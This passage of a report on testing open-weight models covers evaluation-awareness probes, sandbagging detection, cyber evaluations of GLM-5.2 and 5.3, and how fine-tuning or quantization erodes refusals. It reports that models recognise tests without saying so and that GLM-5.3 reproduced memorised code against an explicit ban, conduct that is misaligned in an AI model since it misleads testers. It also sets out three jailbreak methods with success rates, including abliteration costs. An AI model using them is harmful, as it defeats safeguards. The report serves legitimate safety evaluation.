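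Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict the success of prompt attacks that nobody had invented yet, using their five prompt attacks as stand-ins. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. UK AISI then contributed a private attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what clever prompts could achieve, which is useful to developers of hosted models too. But when the attack was new to most of the team, the estimate was too low for five models.

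Tampering results only modestly improved forecasts of exactly how successful prompt attacks would be. Adding them to a forecast based on other prompt attacks raised its correlation with the worst outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. The 65 models are also far from independent cases, because all descend from the same Llama model and most are successive checkpoints from eight training runs. The team repeated the experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests or, in one case, to comply with them. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to succeed more than prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many tampering attacks in one toolkit with standard scoring, so that different teams can run the same tests.

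### Models that recognise a test

Outside an experiment, nobody gives the model a password, so a model that behaved differently in tests would have to recognise them from other cues. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and testers usually look for it in the model's written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that give an AI agent a chance to misbehave, and most of the models almost never mentioned being tested.

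But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent.

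Someone who holds the weights can look in the activations for signs that the model recognizes a test without saying so. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The tester runs pairs of prompts through the model, one announcing a real user and the other an evaluator, and averages the difference between their activations. This average defines a direction, and the position of a new prompt's activations along it is the probe's estimate of how test-like the prompt is. The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

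Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes for six open-weight models, using 16 pairs of prompts. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that the prompt was a test. When the researchers pushed the activations of Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models towards the "test" end of the probe's direction, these models wrote more about being tested. The probes still could not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and for most of the models their scores did no better than a random direction.

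An AUROC of 0.7 also doesn't prove that a model recognises tests, because benchmark questions and ordinary chats look different. Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether transcripts came from tests. Of 37 models, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and one Gemma 2 model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, apparently because it had been recognising the format.

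It is less clear whether recognizing a test makes models behave better. Nayan and colleagues argue that it makes models look safer on benchmarks than they are, but one of their results fits this poorly. Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0 percent. It fell to 13.2 percent when models were told in the prompt that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 percent when they were told that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only for graders, telling them that the situation was real should have made them more compliant.

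Donnelly and colleagues tested the detection methods more directly. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to one set of exam questions, and in 0.1 percent when the prompt said this was not an evaluation. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, comparing probes with two newer tools: the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, and activation oracles, which are model copies trained to answer questions about activations.

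| Method | Median AUROC on four benchmarks, best version |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

On one of the four benchmarks, none of the three detectors was clearly better than guessing. A probe from the same earlier work that Heidari and colleagues followed had a median of 0.485. The experiment may be partly to blame, because the sign is an imperfect label. On tasks that involved tools, it rarely appeared even when the prompt explicitly identified the task as an evaluation. The researchers also built the detectors on the original Qwen model, not the altered one. However, the altered model relied on conspicuous cues, such as multiple-choice formats, which should have made its recognition of evaluations easier to detect.

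Probes performed similarly in the auditing game. A deception probe correctly gave Cedar clearly raised scores, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them. The probe also reacted to Baobab's harmless double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes vary from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception.

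Changing activations has worked better than reading them, at least under favourable conditions. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that resets a small part of a sandbagging model's activations to match those of an honest reference model. This restored hidden skills about as well as fine-tuning did, without any training. But someone who has just downloaded an unfamiliar model is unlikely to have the honest reference that the method needs.

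### What the weights do not show

Downloading a model does not show a tester what data it was trained on. Casper and colleagues note that the documents published with models often leave out how much data the developer filtered. A model that does badly on virology may never have been trained on the relevant papers, or later training may have taught it not to use what it learned from them. Brief fine-tuning can help distinguish these cases, but a record of the training data would be more direct evidence.

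Final weights also do not show when in training a trait appeared. Heidari and colleagues could study this only in the Olmo models, which have public checkpoints from several stages of training. In the base versions, the activations for test prompts already differed from those for ordinary prompts. The first round of fine-tuning made the separation clearer, and later rounds barely changed its direction.

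Limited computing power is a further obstacle. Heidari and colleagues did not have enough to steer all six of their models, the largest of which had 49 billion weights. Some open-weight models have more than a trillion. The other experiments also used models far smaller than that. Che and colleagues used models with 8 billion weights, Nayan and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion, and the sandbagging models in the auditing game had 70 billion.

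Fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it. A common recipe for training all the weights needs about 16 bytes for each, because the program also stores corrections and running averages. For a trillion weights, that comes to 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Cheaper methods train a small set of added weights, but they still have to run the whole model. One attempt is also rarely enough. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning attacks differ in learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and that trying every combination would take too much computing. Testers who can run a model of this size but can't train it still have a private, permanent copy. However, they will struggle to tell whether a skill is missing or hidden.

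## How outside evaluators tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and those of its successor, GLM-5.3, on August 28. By the end of October, government institutes in three countries, a non-profit, a security firm and a rival developer had tested one or both models, mainly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. On one benchmark, the published scores for GLM-5.3 range from 3.8 to 61.1 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the testers set up the model and what they counted as success.

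### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API or any other host. It chose the 8-bit weights over the 16-bit ones because Z.ai appeared to serve 8-bit weights to its own users. It also followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt, the temperature and whether the model keeps its reasoning between steps.

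To catch errors in this set-up, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics). It reproduced Z.ai's results, which also suggests that the lower precision barely reduced performance. But each question in these tests requires only a single answer, so the tests might not expose a fault that appears only when a model works through many steps with tools. Even on short questions, small choices in the set-up affected scores, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics.

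CAISI accessed the American models through APIs, with their system-level safeguards switched off for the capability tests. Every model kept its model-level safeguards. CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 that had been abliterated, meaning that its weights had been edited to stop it from refusing requests.

The main cyber test was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do something it should not. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of available flags the model captures.

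| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

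Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.2 was far behind it on ExploitBench but nearly level on the science questions. The gap was also wide on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark of its own. Exposure to public test questions could explain part of these differences. The science questions may also have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

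#### From scores to months

To combine its benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success depends only on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91 percent of the time.

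By this measure, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It therefore lagged by about four months in cyber and six overall. The formula assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all models. If a developer trains heavily on one kind of task, this assumption fails, and the estimated lag depends on how many tasks of that kind the test includes.

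CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, a month after the weights.

### Refusals and the wording of a request

CAISI changed the configuration for its safeguard tests. It tested the American models with the system-level safeguards that public users encounter, including classifiers, and GLM-5.2 with only the safeguards Z.ai had trained into its weights, which are all it would have on a user's own machine.

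CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks. Those tasks require working attack code, but nothing in them indicates that the user means harm, and security professionals build exploits for legitimate reasons. A criminal could therefore get the same help by not mentioning a malicious purpose.

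GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the results do not show how useful the answers would be to someone trying to cause harm.

The French non-profit SaferAI reached an apparently different conclusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks, meaning tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. Given CAISI's figures, both results could be right. If SaferAI presented its cyber tasks as technical exercises, they were more like CAISI's ten exploit tasks, which GLM-5.2 accepted, than its 30 requests with a stated criminal purpose. The same may be true in biology, where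 a question can be sensitive without sounding malicious. This explanation is inferred from the description of the tasks, and comparing the actual prompts would settle it.

SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. CAISI avoided this problem by measuring capability with system-level safeguards off. It therefore compared GLM-5.2 with versions of the American models that ordinary customers cannot use.

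CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because it used prompting alone.

### The British estimate of the lag

The UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). Eighteen were at the level of people with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and eight at expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

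UK AISI also used simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The institute did not use the developers' own services to run the open-weight models and did not specially tune its set-up for them.

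On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little less than seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore gives the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for models it tested in 2025. The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks and the higher one from The Last Ones, so 4 to 7 months is not a margin of error around one estimate. The institute treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

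DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the range of 4 to 7 months less well. It lagged by five months on the narrow tasks, but its lag on The Last Ones must have been more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The range describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model the institute had tested.

AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. The token limit doesn't seem to explain the lag, because the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each. A set-up that doesn't suit the model would be harder to notice than a token limit that is too low, and a later Japanese test of GLM-5.3 had this problem.

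Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again. Cost wasn't much of an obstacle either. At the developers' listed prices, a full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

#### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable models achieved it on an average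 of 20 of the 41 tasks.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, though the network had no active defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The 24 percent for GLM-5.2 is higher than the 21.4 percent CAISI had reported that same month. The difference is almost three times the standard error of the earlier score, so chance alone probably does not explain it. Even closely related testers using the same benchmark can get scores a few points apart, which makes small gaps between models hard to interpret.

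### GLM-5.3, from hosted service to public weights

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* adds that at first only these partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes its gains to further training.

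The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training affects a downloaded copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a hosted model |
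| August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its analysis |
| October 29 | News outlets report Irregular's results |
| October 30 | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its evaluation |

CAISI was the quickest of these evaluators, but its assessment still came 20 days after the weights were released. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each ExploitBench task, gave partial credit, and tested the American models with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent and the best American model scored 100 percent. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4 and 44.4. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models.

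The gap between GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 and GLM-5.3's 61.1 may overstate the improvement. The 61.1 is the best of three attempts, which will generally beat a typical attempt, and CAISI's July report does not describe the 21.4 that way. The Japanese evaluation gives a better comparison because it ran both models under the same conditions.

### Anthropic's tests of a competitor

Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 in isolated environments against targets set up for the tests. On ExploitBench, it counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7 percent). With 41 tasks, that would be ten attempts per task. If the attempts were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test does not show which model is better. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so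 the true uncertainty is larger.

On a second benchmark, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, and Vonk reports that Anthropic sees this as crossing a threshold. The numbers are small for such a conclusion. If 4 percent means four tasks out of 100, and the two GLM models were equally able, all four successes would still go to GLM-5.3 by chance about 6 percent of the time. The ExploitBench results are stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 can do something GLM-5.2 could not.

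Anthropic's near-tie and CAISI's four-month lag both place GLM-5.3 at about the level that closed models had reached in the spring. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model that Anthropic had announced in April, four months before Z.ai presented GLM-5.3. The CAISI comparison was with the best American models that CAISI could access in September.

An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another Anthropic session, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human help. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. These are single cases with an expert in charge, so they show what is possible but not how often the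 models would succeed.

#### Three ways past the refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses when someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways to get around this refusal in a simulated setting, running each variant 50 times.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Against Claude through its API |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the attack is an authorised exercise | 64% | Tried, and Claude refused |
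| Writing the start of the model's reasoning as if it had already agreed | 92% | The API does not allow it |
| Removing the refusals from the weights | 100% | Impossible without the weights |

Fasano and colleagues conclude that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. For two of the three methods, this result reflects attackers' limited access to Claude and does not show that its own refusals would hold if an attacker had its weights. The comparison is still a fair assessment of the risk from each product, because someone attacking a hosted model does not have the weights.

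Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove the refusals, at a cost of roughly $4,400. The company estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edited copy refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90 percent for the original, and did no worse on science questions. No other test in the timeline includes the cost of turning the published checkpoint into one that rarely refuses.

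#### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic benefits commercially if customers and governments consider open weights dangerous, because GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor to Claude and Anthropic does not publish its own weights. Vonk points out that Anthropic's analysis describes the release as lacking meaningful safeguards but does not mention the two weeks Z.ai spent on safety work. He thinks both accounts could be true, because whatever Z.ai added in that time could be removed.

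The capability scores are easier to check than the judgement about safeguards. Z.ai reported a high ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, and two government institutes that sell no models measured roughly the same score. Anthropic's figure for complete exploits is also consistent with the Japanese results. The refusal tests have less independent support. Irregular saw the model accept every offensive task it was given but did not repeat Anthropic's three methods.

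### What Irregular and the Japanese institute added

Irregular tested the official checkpoint on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route into a simulated network and carry out an attack in several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. This measure is generous because it counts a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten the same as one that always succeeds. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

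According to Pogorelec, Irregular had seen this kind of progress in closed models since GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. So the lag on long attacks could be as much as eight months. UK AISI also found a longer lag on whole attacks than on narrow tasks, though it tested GLM-5.2.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect a change without analysing its logic. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory even when Irregular forbade it, and reached correct answers that way. A tester who looked only at the answers would have overestimated the model's skill at finding flaws and missed that it had disobeyed an instruction.

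ExploitBench may have a similar weakness, since it uses published flaws. Someone attacking a system that lacks an old patch may not care whether the model remembered the exploit or worked it out. But the session in which Anthropic's researcher found previously unknown flaws is better evidence than the benchmark of whether the model can find new ones.

#### A misleading first result

On October 2, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, reported that advanced exploit-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 came out after the models compared in that report, so the institute repeated the test on it, with one attempt per ExploitBench task and a limit of 300 exchanges. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that GLM-5.3's attack-code ability was more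 than twice that of the previous model.

GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had not called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it wrote in those tasks could not earn points. The logs contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 percent of exchanges.

The fault was probably in the test harness, the program that passes tasks and tool results to the model. The institute changed the harness to send earlier reasoning back to the model at each step, include the reasoning it received in the context, and explicitly request reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then submitted something for every task and averaged 8.34 points, nearly fourteen times its first score. GLM-5.2's score rose from 2.80 to 3.37. The institute made all three changes at once, so it could not say how much each had mattered.

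CAISI had preserved the model's reasoning when it tested GLM-5.2, as Z.ai recommended. But its two checks against Z.ai's scores might not have caught the Japanese fault, because neither required the model to carry its reasoning through a long series of tool calls. A better check for an agent test would be to reproduce a published score on another agent test. The first outsider to test a model may have only the developer's figures to compare with.

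After the correction, GLM-5.3 reached the highest exploit level on eight tasks, GLM-5.2 on none and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. The grader ran the submitted code, so a convincing description of an attack earned no points. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reliable than the one between the two GLM models, because the Opus average of 5.22 comes from the October 2 report and the old settings may have lowered it too. All the exploits ran against V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser.

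### Comparing the ExploitBench scores

Converted to percentages, the published results look like this:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4 | – | Mythos Preview 57.2 | Partial credit |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24 | – | Kimi K3 32 | Partial credit |
| Z.ai | – | about 54 | – | Partial credit |
| CAISI, September | – | 61.1 | Best American score 100 | Partial credit, best of three attempts |
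| Anthropic | – | 12.2 | Mythos Preview 13.7 | Complete exploits only |
| Japanese institute, first settings | 17.5 | 3.8 | Opus 4.8 32.6 | Partial credit, one attempt |
| Japanese institute, corrected settings | 21.0 | 52.1 | Not run again | Partial credit, one attempt |

Apart from the faulty run, the partial-credit scores for GLM-5.3 are between 52 and 61. CAISI's score is the highest, as expected for a best-of-three result. Anthropic's 12.2 percent looks like an outlier because it counts only complete exploits. As a rough check, the Japanese institute's corrected results show that GLM-5.3 ran arbitrary code in seven of 41 tasks, or 17 percent. If Anthropic also defines a complete exploit as running arbitrary code, the two results agree within the uncertainty of 41 attempts.

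### Which findings apply to a modified copy

Anyone with similar resources can still repeat the testers' successful attacks with the original GLM-5.3, but a modified copy may be better or worse at them. Removing the refusals did not lower the science scores Anthropic measured, which suggests but does not prove that hacking skill would remain too. Heavy compression or training for an unrelated purpose could reduce that skill.

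The failures are a much less reliable guide to what modified copies can do. GLM-5.2 never reached the top level in the Japanese test, but Z.ai did further training from the same base and produced a model that reached it on eight tasks. Few users have Z.ai's resources, but the example shows that a checkpoint's low score can't be treated as a ceiling for its derivatives. The Japanese institute gave a similar warning about its own results, according to 日本時事新聞. The lag estimates have the same limitation because they compare official checkpoints. A modified copy of an open-weight model might match a closed model sooner than those estimates imply. Refusal rates are the least reliable guide to how modified copies behave, as Anthropic's edited copy of GLM-5.3 shows.

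For a company that adapts one of these models to its own business, some of the less publicised results matter more than exploit scores. CAISI tested whether hostile instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents could take over GLM-5.2 while it worked as an assistant. None of 31 public attacks succeeded, but attacks that an automated system tailored to the model were more successful. Fine-tuning on the company's documents might weaken that resistance or leave it intact, and it might also change how often GLM-5.3 breaks instructions. The company would therefore have to run both tests again on the copy it intends to use.

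## How fine-tuning and other changes alter test results

People who adapt an open-weight model to their work, or shrink it to fit on a laptop, tend to test whatever they meant to improve. They are less likely to test whether the model still refuses the requests it used to refuse, although it can stop refusing some of them even as it improves at its new task.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, usually only slightly. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed that it can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through an API, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model for one pass over public datasets of everyday instructions and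 answers, then sent it harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | – | 0% → 18.8% |

A quick check could miss damage of this size. Someone who tried ten harmful requests on the Alpaca version of Llama would have about a 17 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.839^10). Refusals also weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others, so an overall score can understate the loss in the category a particular user cares about.

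Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased harmful answers. Adding 250 examples of safe answers to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 percent to 21.8 percent, but with 1,000 examples the rate was still 22.1 percent. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing the damage fine-tuning does to safety, reports that this damage has since appeared in several families of open-weight models.

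### Variation between fine-tuning runs

Two people who fine-tune the same model in the same way can get noticeably different safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on a subset of Alpaca of the same size (14,624 examples). They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which affects, among other things, the order of the examples. Together with one further experiment, these runs produced 150 checkpoints. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which contains 440 unsafe requests and scores a model by the share it fulfils.

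Fine-tuning raised the score in every combination, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes over the Dolly dataset, a Llama copy could score 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A researcher comparing one model trained with a new safety method to one trained without it could easily mistake a gap like that for an effect of the method.

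Part of the spread in scores came from the test itself. At a temperature of 0.7, one checkpoint's scores differed across five repetitions, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When prompted for insults aimed at Asian students, one Llama copy produced a reprimand to the user on one attempt and xenophobic remarks on another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama copies more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on the Mistral ones.

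To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the training questions and then trained it on those answers. Its score rose far less than with human-written answers, so the damage came mainly from new content or a new style rather than from the mechanics of training. The size of all these effects is hard to interpret because the paper calls its starting models instruction-tuned but links to the base versions, which would have had few refusals to lose.

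By contrast, the hosted GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness score fell after fine-tuning on the same data, probably because OpenAI adds its own protections during or after customers' training. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions. Anyone who fine-tunes downloaded weights has to supply such protections themselves.

### Adapters

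Fraser and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set, called an adapter. For a table of weights W, the model computes with W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A has the same small number of rows, called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1 percent as many.

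A user loads an adapter alongside the original model file and can remove it later, and all earlier test results still apply to the model without it. While the adapter is loaded, the refusal results are as doubtful as after any other fine-tuning. Someone may also attach an adapter to a checkpoint that the adapter's maker never tried it with.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained an adapter for Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent the adapted model 291 harmful requests in each language and used a safety classifier to flag unsafe answers. The flagged share rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent in Korean but hardly moved in English, so a company that repeated only its English tests would have missed the problem. Leaving Korean out of the training data made no detectable difference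 to the Korean result, so testing only the languages used in training could also miss such a change.

The classifier's results overstated the damage, however. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read a sample of answers without knowing which copy of the model each came from. All three found an increase, but of 6 to 10 percentage points rather than the classifier's 14. One of the researchers, also reading blind, found no increase. The classifier also flagged Korean answers to harmless questions more often when they came from the adapted model, by 5.5 percentage points, so its results probably partly reflected a change in writing style.

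The size of the weight changes did not explain the loss, because random changes as large as the adapter's had no detectable effect on the Korean rate. The adapted model was also not simply worse at everything, since a second adapter, for summarising news, brought the summaries closer to the reference versions and still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points.

### Quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights without further training, but it can still make the model more or less likely to produce harmful content. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts at its original precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. In a different test, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B continued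 into harmful content 18.0 percent of the time at its original precision and 24.2 percent at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya compared each copy with its original on the same prompts. For Llama, 67 of the 400 outcomes changed, 54 towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. If rounding had no overall effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so we would expect about 33.5 towards refusal, with a standard deviation of √67 / 2, or 4.1. The observed 54 is five standard deviations higher. A changed answer to a single prompt is much weaker evidence of an overall effect, because even 8-bit copies changed the outcome on 3 to 10 percent of prompts in the test with a prewritten opening, while the overall rates stayed about the same.

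The effect depended on the exact pattern of rounding errors. When Kaya shuffled the errors or replaced them with random ones of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. Another 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, rounds differently and shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5.

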